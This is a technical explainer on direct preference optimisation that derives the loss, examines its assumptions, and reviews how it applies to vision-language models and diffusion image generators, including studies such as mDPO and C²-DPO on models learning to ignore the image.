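# Direct preference optimisation for vision-language models and image generators

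## How preference optimisation works for text, and what it assumes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on examples that each contain a prompt and two outputs, one of which was preferred by a person or by a model standing in for one. Training shifts probability towards the preferred output and away from the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people like, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that score well. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists four networks that RLHF must hold in memory: the language model, a reference copy of it, the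 reward model and a "critic" that steadies the reinforcement learning. DPO needs only the first two and does not sample outputs during training.

On text, DPO compared well with reinforcement learning. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. When human judges compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's in 58% of cases. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters. The paper suggests generative models for other kinds of data as a direction for future work, and researchers soon took this up. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys work in all three fields.

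The loss itself fits on one line. Whether that line still makes sense once a picture enters depends on where it comes from.

### Four steps from comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

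$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, a property that DPO uses in its last step.

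Next comes the goal of training, which DPO takes over from RLHF. The model $\pi$ should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the outputs that $\pi$ itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because a reward model is accurate only for outputs like the ones it learned from, and because a model trained without the penalty may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

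This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they merge into one, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over outputs; it only fails to sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, on which $\pi$ has no influence. The rest is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best model is

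$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model writes them equally often. A has a reward of 0.1 and B a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model writes A 73% of the time; with $\beta = 1$, it writes A only 52.5% of the time. $Z$ has one term for each possible answer, so here it has two. For real text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, it has about $10^{470}$. Nobody can compute that sum, so nobody can use the formula as it stands.

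It can, however, be turned round. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the output, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference. In the example with two answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio terms are 0.038 for A and −0.062 for B. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 0.1, as the true rewards do.

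What remains is a formula for the choice probability that contains only two models. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the choices that people made. Each output now has an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

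For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the rewriting costs no generality: under mild conditions, every reward function matches the log-ratio of some model, up to a constant for each prompt.

Subtracting the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt cancels $\beta \log Z(x)$. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, instead use single outputs with a rating, such as a thumbs-up, because such data are far more plentiful than comparisons. With only one output, the term stays in the equation, so their method learns an estimate of it for each prompt alongside the language model.

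### What a training step does

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred output and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred output, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The implied probability that a person would choose the preferred output is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69.

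Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, determines how much each pair counts.

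| Gap between the two log-ratios (beta 0.1) | Margin | Implied preference probability | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round gets nearly full weight in the gradient, while a pair ranked correctly by a large margin gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the language model could degenerate. But the weight never quite reaches zero, so if a pair has one label and no dissenting vote, the loss keeps falling for as long as the margin grows. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL penalty, which was explicit in RLHF, binds in DPO only at the exact optimum. Before the model reaches that optimum, no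 separate term pulls it back towards the reference.

### Six assumptions

Some assumptions are explicit in the derivation, while others concern the data or how people use the result. Even text does not satisfy all of them perfectly.

1. The preference depends on the whole input. The prompt appears in every term of the derivation, and the person who gave the label was judging answers to that prompt. The loss, though, depends only on the margin. If some feature of the answers alone, such as their length or tone, separates preferred from rejected outputs, the model can drive the loss down without using the prompt.

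2. Both outputs share one input. The partition function belongs to a prompt. If the two outputs answered different prompts, $x_w$ and $x_l$, the subtraction would leave $\beta \log Z(x_w) - \beta \log Z(x_l)$ in the margin, and neither term is one that anybody can compute.

3. The model's log-likelihood can be computed. Language models make this easy, because they write one token at a time. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A single pass through the network yields all the factors, and the result is exact.

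4. One number per output sums up its quality. Scores have to add up. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry model requires that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Should they in fact do so 73% of the time, their ranking is perfectly consistent and still no set of scores fits it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that suitable scores exist exactly when the log-odds cancel around every such triple, and that a larger network does not remove the error when they fail to. Human preferences can even run in circles, A over B over C over A, which Raheja and Pochhi put down to comparisons in which different qualities decide. Annotators who disagree with one another add to the trouble.

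5. A larger margin means a better preferred output. The margin measures movement away from the reference model and not the place where the model ends up. Say the reference model is 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected output as the preferred one (a difference of 10 in log-probability). After training to a margin of 0.5, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the model is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. That seems too strong: by their own formula the RLHF optimum can favour the rejected output too, and a DPO loss minimised exactly, on data that follow Bradley-Terry, leads to that same optimum. Their practical warning stands, however. A falling loss is no proof that the model has come to favour what people favour. Nor does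 the margin fix the direction in which either output moves, since log-ratios of −8 and −13 also give 0.5; when the preferred output loses probability in this way, the name for it is likelihood displacement.

6. The reference model could have produced the outputs in the pairs. In the original recipe it did: Rafailov and colleagues prescribe sampling both outputs from the reference model and then collecting labels. They could not always follow this themselves. For one dialogue dataset the answers came from a large model that they could not identify, so they fine-tuned a smaller one on the preferred answers and took the result as their reference. Where the reference probability of an output is zero, Raheja and Pochhi note, the implicit reward has no value at all, and where that probability is tiny the reward is unreliable.

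### When the image is part of the input

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. It usually joins two networks that were trained separately, an image encoder and a language model. The image encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, both trained on images paired with captions, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small connecting layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, with the converted vectors and the question as context. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses two compact models of this kind. Bunny-v1.0-3B joins SigLIP to the language model Phi-2, and its developers trained it on 2 million image-text pairs and then on 695,000 examples of instructions with answers. LLaVA-v1.5-7B joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna.

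For DPO, hardly anything seems to change. The input $x$ becomes a pair, the image $m$ and the question $q$, and the loss reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right).$$

The derivation holds unchanged when the prompt includes a picture. The output is still text, so its likelihood is an exact product of token probabilities. Both answers respond to the same picture and question, so the partition function $Z(m,q)$ cancels as before.

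The assumption that the preference depends on the whole input is harder to satisfy when the input includes an image. Whether "two dogs on a beach" is a better answer than "three dogs on a beach" depends on the image. But the language model's training on text has already made some answers much more probable than others, and the wording of two answers may be enough to tell the preferred one from the rejected one. Wang and colleagues use the term "unconditional preference" for the result, in which the model learns to favour certain answers whatever the image shows. One remedy is to hold the answer fixed and compare two images, but the two sides of the comparison then have different inputs, so the partition function may not cancel.

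The data also make two further assumptions doubtful. A long description of a picture contains many statements, some true and some hallucinated (without support in the image), but a single label has to cover them all. The answers also tend to come from models other than the one being trained. Wang and colleagues drew their 10,000 training pairs from Silkie, a collection of answers by twelve VLMs, and used them to train Bunny, a later model. How likely Bunny was to write those answers is an open question, but anyone with the model can compute the exact likelihoods.

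### When the image is the output

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure in two halves. The first half, which needs no learning, mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, with more noise at each timestep $t$ until only noise is left. In the second half, a network receives the noisy image, the timestep and, in a text-to-image generator, the prompt, and predicts the noise that was added. Its training loss is the denoising error, the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts. The early steps settle the overall layout and the later ones the fine detail. In the original form of the procedure, generation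 typically takes about 1,000 steps.

Flow matching also turns noise into images, but it trains the network on straight paths between the two. In the formulation given in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), training draws an image $x$ and a noise sample $\epsilon$ and blends them as $x_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t x$, which runs from pure noise at $t=0$ to the clean image at $t=1$. (Some papers number the line the other way.) The network predicts the velocity along that line, $x - \epsilon$, and the loss is again a squared error. For a single pixel with noise value −0.4 and image value 0.8, the velocity is 1.2. A quarter of the way along, the pixel's value is −0.1, and adding three quarters of 1.2 brings it to 0.8. In practice, many images could fit the same blend, so the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all of them. Generation starts from noise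 and follows the predicted velocity in a number of short steps. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats flow matching as a form of diffusion, and *NoiseShift* (2025) names Stable Diffusion 3 among the image generators that use it. Such generators commonly apply the same method to a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels.

Neither kind of training ever produces the quantity that DPO needs, the probability of a finished image. A language model reaches a given sentence by one route, token after token. A diffusion model can reach a given image through endless different sequences of noisy intermediate images, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them:

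$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_T.$$

No one can evaluate this integral exactly for a neural network, so diffusion models train on an evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the true log-likelihood and splits into denoising errors at the separate timesteps. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that, if time is continuous, one can estimate the likelihood by solving a differential equation. But that takes many passes through the network for one image, and DPO would have to repeat it for both images of every pair as the model changes, which makes it impractical for training.

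The assumption that text satisfies most easily, that the log-probability of an output can be computed exactly, fails for diffusion image generators. The usual fix keeps the form of the DPO loss but replaces the log-ratios with differences in denoising error between the trained model and the reference model. The assumption of a shared input still holds, since two images made for the same prompt have the same partition function, which cancels.

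For text, the margin measures how much training has changed the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a diffusion model, it compares denoising errors at particular noise levels. Probability may be a poor measure of quality, but these errors are even further from anything a viewer would notice. People also judge the finished image, while training has to spread that single judgement over timesteps that affect the image in different ways. The judgement may combine faithfulness to the prompt with anatomy, composition and taste. If the pairs come from an older generator, there is no exact likelihood for checking whether the reference model could have produced them.

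Even the assumption that preferences depend on the whole input is less reliable than it looks. The prompt for an image is often a single line, and a preference for saturated colours can decide a comparison under almost any prompt.

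## Images as input: training that ignores the picture

A vision-language model can lower its DPO loss by learning an unconditional preference, which depends on the text alone, just as it can by making better use of the picture. Such a preference is a tendency learned in training and differs from hallucination, which is an error in an answer. A model with an unconditional preference can still be right when the answer it favours happens to fit the picture. It can also hallucinate for unrelated reasons, for instance because its image encoder cannot resolve a small object.

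Language bias from before preference training is harder to separate from unconditional preference. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) measured this bias by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the next token with and without the picture. As LLaVA's captions of ordinary photographs grew longer, the difference shrank and the captions mentioned more objects that were not in the photograph. They point out that a small difference is not an error in itself, because a model can finish the word after "Peanut bu" without the picture.

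*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a modest bias in six newer models. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example, and asked the models for the colour. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of naming the colour in the picture by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the models still named it for 64 to 79% of the clean images. So a VLM may well have some bias towards plausible text before preference training begins, and DPO could correct that bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

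### The experiment without images

In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny twice on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs, once with the pictures and once with only the questions and answers. They then tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about pictures on which GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 6. The version trained without pictures scored about the same as the other, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues blamed DPO's disappointing results on its objective, which in their view lets a model neglect the image even when the data contain one. Earlier researchers had blamed poor preference data.

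The experiment shows that, for this model and this test, the benefit of DPO did not depend on having the pictures in training. It doesn't show that the run with pictures ignored them, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. The benefit was also small. DPO with pictures raised Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 2.28, or about 16 marks out of a possible 576. On Object HalBench, which checks image descriptions for objects that aren't there, the share of faulty responses rose from 43.0% to 44.3%. The same recipe lowered the MMHalBench score of the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 2.19 to 2.14. When ordinary DPO helps this little, a version without pictures can match it easily. Results from one small model on one benchmark are not enough to support a general claim about DPO.

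The preference pairs may also lead models to ignore the picture. If the wording alone shows which answer the annotator preferred, a model can reduce the loss without using the picture. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* by training Bradley-Terry reward models on three public preference datasets. Models trained and tested without pictures picked the preferred answer 85.4% of the time on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V. With pictures, the figures were 87.1%, 100% and 87.0%.

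POVID is the extreme case because its rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations inserted, and the insertions leave traces in the wording. The text-only models remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, so length explains only a little of the effect.

These shortcuts do not carry over to other data. Reward models trained with pictures averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. In one combination of training and test data, accuracy was 47.8%, which is below chance. Li and colleagues also compared the unfamiliar pairs that a text-only model got right with those it got wrong. The models with pictures were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder or mislabelled, but a gap that large suggests that the models relied on the text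 even though they had the image. This is better evidence than the Bunny experiment, which only compared final scores. However, it concerns separate reward models, which are closely related to DPO's implicit reward but not the same.

### How the text alone can satisfy the loss

The algebra comes from Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*. Take the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, given a picture $m$ and a question $q$. It splits into a part that the model would produce with no picture at all and a part that the picture adds:

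$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{T} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{V(m)}.$$

The text part $T$ is positive if the question alone makes the preferred answer more likely. The image part $V(m)$ is positive if the picture helps the preferred answer more than the rejected one. Feng and colleagues leave the reference model out of this gap. With it restored, the DPO margin is

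$$\beta\,\big[(T_\theta - T_{\text{ref}}) + (V_\theta(m) - V_{\text{ref}}(m))\big].$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the text part and the image part, so raising either part by 20 lowers the loss by the same amount.

Suppose a picture shows two dogs on a beach and the question is how many dogs there are. The preferred answer is "two dogs" and the rejected answer is "three dogs". With $\beta$ at 0.1, suppose training raises the text part by 20 and leaves the image part unchanged. The last two columns show the same model given a picture of three dogs.

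| | Text part | Image part, two dogs | Gap, two dogs | Image part, three dogs | Gap, three dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| After training | 19 | 1.5 | 20.5 | −1.5 | 17.5 |

The margin on the training pair is now 2, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. By DPO's measure, the model has learned this pair well, so the pair now has less weight in the gradient. But when shown a picture of three dogs, the model has gone from favouring "three dogs" by 12 to 1 to favouring "two dogs" by about 40 million to 1.

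Feng and colleagues focus mainly on another failure, in which the image part is small. They describe two forms. In one, across-image insensitivity, replacing a picture that supports the preferred answer with one that doesn't hardly changes the gap. Because the text part is the same for both pictures, $V(m)$ must be nearly equal for the two. In their example, a model's preference is almost the same whether the picture shows outdoor reading or a picnic.

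Within-image insensitivity means that the model misses the important detail in a single picture and, for example, mistakes a screwdriver for a toilet brush. Feng and colleagues derive it from the first form plus one more condition. Suppose that the picture with this detail masked changes the log-probability of either answer by at most $\varepsilon$, and that restoring the detail changes the gap by at most $\delta$. Then the size of $V(m)$ for the complete picture is at most $\delta + 2\varepsilon$, so the picture contributes very little to the choice when both bounds are small.

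The model in the dog example has neither fault. Switching pictures moves its gap by 3, a twentyfold change in the odds, both before and after training. After training it still answers "two" every time, because the text part has grown too large for that change to affect the answer. A model can therefore be sensitive to the image and still have learned an unconditional preference.

Widening the gap between the answers, as DPO does, doesn't necessarily improve the use of the image. When the image part is zero, the gap equals the text part, which training can still increase. *PEA-DPO* argues that widening the gap does help, but this relies on the mistaken claim that the whole gap must be near zero whenever the image part is. The method's other term, which compares two pictures, does not have this problem.

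Feng and colleagues also compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 pictures, some intact and some with the key content removed. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both in the original model and after DPO. This suggests that the model was already insensitive to image content before DPO, and that DPO didn't fix the problem. The evidence is weak, however, because two versions of the same picture should have similar representations.

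### Contextual Preference Gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a way to measure how much a learned preference depends on the input. Write $M(x)$ for the DPO margin between two answers given the input $x$, and let $x'$ be the same input with something useful taken out. The Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the difference:

$$\mathrm{CPG}(x,x') = M(x) - M(x').$$

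In the main tests, $x$ consists of an image, a question and an accurate caption, and $x'$ is the same input without the caption. If the margin is 1.2 with the caption and 0.9 without it, the CPG is 0.3.

Across several models, a higher CPG was associated with fewer hallucinations on both Object HalBench and AMBER, another test of image descriptions. Ko and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two variants: SimPO, which needs no reference model, and RDPO, which corrects for answer length. They computed the CPG on 2,000 training examples, and the values clustered around zero under all three methods.

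The term "context blindness" overstates what a CPG near zero shows. The CPG, like the margin, is relative to the reference model, so a value near zero means that training added no further use of the caption. For example, if the caption shifts the log-odds between two answers by 4 in both the reference model and the trained model, the CPG is zero, but the trained model uses the caption as much as the reference model does.

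Their remedy, C²-DPO, puts the CPG into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) + \lambda_c\,\big[-\log \sigma(\mathrm{CPG}(x,x'))\big] + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x').$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the full input. The second trains the model to have a larger margin with the caption than without it. A model could satisfy that term just by lowering the margin without the caption, so the third term trains it to keep the preferred answer ahead in that case too. The partition function still cancels because each margin compares answers to a single input.

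Ko and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL-2B, as percentages of responses with a hallucination, include a supplementary test in which they degraded the input in other ways:

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO, no captions | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C²-DPO, caption removed | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| C²-DPO, caption from another example | 1.6 | 17.1 |
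| C²-DPO, image removed | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| C²-DPO, noise added to image | 1.7 | 18.1 |

The paper's headline 36% reduction is the drop from 2.5% to 1.6% when compared with DPO with captions, which had already produced most of the improvement over the original model. Wang and colleagues used a 300-item version of Object HalBench, so 2.5% is seven or eight faulty responses and 1.6% is about five. The paper also reports a 60% fall in hallucinated mentions of objects, but the drop it lists, from 1.6 to 1.0, is 38%.

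The correlation between CPG and hallucination doesn't prove that one causes the other, and an ablation gives some reason to doubt that it does. When Ko and colleagues added only the CPG term to DPO with captions, Qwen's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, and LLaVA's stayed at 5.9%. The rates fell only when they used all three terms together, so a higher CPG evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. With only the CPG term added, the margin without the caption may have collapsed because no other term maintained it.

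The main test never removes a picture, which is the bigger limitation when asking whether training ignores pictures. Ko and colleagues found that the added use of a caption was near zero, but a caption is more text. The last two rows of the table are more relevant, and they show C²-DPO doing slightly worse on AMBER than plain DPO with captions. Ko and colleagues suggest that degrading the picture destroys the evidence the answers should be based on, which weakens the contrast. The caption may also contribute, because it stays in the input and describes the scene correctly, so the model can tell the answers apart without the picture. The differences are less than one point, so the safest reading is that contrasting images brought no benefit on AMBER.

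### Would better pairs be enough?

Training increases the text part only if doing so lowers the average loss over the data. Suppose the question about the dogs has a second training pair, in which the picture shows three dogs and the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. Raising the text part by 20 now lowers the loss on the first pair to 0.13 but raises it on the second to 2.13. The average is 1.13, worse than the 0.69 at the start. With pairs balanced in this way, the loss can fall only through the image part, so ordinary DPO would have to use the picture.

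Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, provide the strongest evidence that most of the improvement comes from such data rather than from the preference loss. They fine-tuned eight VLMs on 1,886 pairs from NaturalBench, a benchmark that asks the same question about two photographs with different correct answers. The test groups two questions with two pictures, and a model gets credit for a group only if all four answers are right, so a model that ignores the pictures scores zero. Supervised training on the correct answers, with no preference loss, raised this score by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding a preference loss designed to compare the two pictures raised it by another 0.1 to 4.3 points.

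Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.3% to 38.9% with supervised training and to 39.8% with the special loss. Another version ranked the two photographs' answers against each other, which is close to ordinary DPO on balanced pairs, and reached 37.6%. The special loss had a clearer effect on the models' probabilities, which reacted 6 to 25% more strongly to a change of picture than with supervised training. Contrasting a photograph with a similar one whose answer need not differ was worse than supervised training for seven of the eight models. All this training and testing used one benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its format.

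Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner demonstration. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, rewarded VLMs for correct answers and, in some runs, withheld the images during training. When tested with images, the models trained without them still showed about half of the normal improvement at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Ye and colleagues then built scenes with questions that never name the target, so that only the picture can reveal it. Training on grey canvases then produced essentially no improvement. When they kept the real images but added a caption that answered the question, making the picture unnecessary, the improvement shrank by nearly two thirds.

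Xie and Alanwar saw something similar in a robot controller that follows written instructions. They painted a coloured square on every training frame, in a colour that identified the task. After 15,005 training steps, the controller had not learned to use the colour. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a controller trained without squares. The instructions alone were enough to fit the training data. For a model to learn to use pictures, the pictures must be informative and the text must be insufficient without them.

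Training data that requires the picture is hard to build. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), reinforcement learning on physics problems that are supposed to require a figure raised accuracy even with the figures masked. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the text, but deleting only the numbers, only the answer options or only the formulas usually left some gain, so no single clue was responsible. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to clean such shortcuts out of preference data, since people may not be able to see them. They instead give more weight to pairs on which a text-only model fails, which raised their reward models' average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

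Other researchers change how they generate the answers. A common method is to correct the mistakes in a model's answer and prefer the corrected version. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, argue that the original and corrected answers then depend on the picture to about the same degree, so their gradients nearly cancel in the parameters that handle vision. This is doubtful as a general rule, because two gradients of equal size cancel only if they point the same way, and those for "two dogs" and "three dogs" need not. They instead have the model write the preferred answer with the help of an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and the rejected one from a picture in which that region is partly erased, which ties the difference between the answers to something visible. But if answers written from damaged pictures are, say, consistently vaguer, the model can again learn to tell the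 two apart from the text alone.

There is also direct evidence that the loss matters. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduced Image-DPO, which keeps the answer fixed and contrasts a picture with an edited, blurred or pixelated copy. It outscored ordinary DPO on every measure. To check whether the extra pictures explained this, the researchers ran ordinary DPO on answer pairs with the same corrupted pictures as input, and they interpret the result as support for the new objective. This is a fair control for the extra pictures, but it leaves the wording of the two answers unchanged, so the model can still use any shortcut in the text. The experiment does not test pairs in which changing the picture reverses the preference.

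Present evidence suggests that balanced pairs would remove most of the problem where people can make them. This works for short questions with a definite answer, like the number of dogs. Longer answers, such as a paragraph describing a street scene, can't be balanced this way because no second photograph makes every preferred sentence false and every rejected one true. The contrast then has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the loss.

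## Comparing two images instead of two answers

Wang and colleagues put the contrast into the loss by changing the picture instead of the answer. Their method, mDPO, takes a question $q$ and its preferred answer $y_w$, and trains the model to find that answer more likely with the true image $m_w$ than with a damaged copy $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

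The damaged copy is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. It still resembles the original but shows too little of it to support the answer.

When the answer is the same for both images, the model can't lower the loss using the text alone, because the text's contribution is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Making "two dogs" equally more likely for every image doesn't change the loss. Only changes that depend on the image can lower it.

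The image-pair loss can't replace ordinary DPO, because it doesn't train the model to prefer the better of two answers. mDPO therefore sums the two losses and adds an anchor term that keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. This combined loss rewards the model for using the image, but doesn't prevent it from also learning to prefer some answers regardless of the image.

### Results from mDPO

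Wang and colleagues trained two models with DPO and with mDPO on the same 10,000 pairs. Coverage is the share of the objects in a picture that the model's description mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | AMBER, faulty responses (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, none | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
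| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

mDPO hallucinated less than DPO on every test, and experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHalBench found mDPO's as good or better for 89% of the questions. About half of Bunny's advantage over DPO on that benchmark comes from one of its eight question types, questions that assume something false about the picture. There the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes such as colour, the untrained model scored 3.92 and the mDPO version 3.08.

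Bunny's descriptions also included fewer of the objects actually in the images, with coverage falling by 8.2 points with mDPO and 1.5 with DPO. Wang and colleagues call the drop minor, but descriptions that mention less have fewer chances to include hallucinations, so this may explain some of Bunny's improvement. LLaVA is better evidence for the method because its coverage stayed slightly above the starting level while its rate of faulty responses on AMBER fell by ten points.

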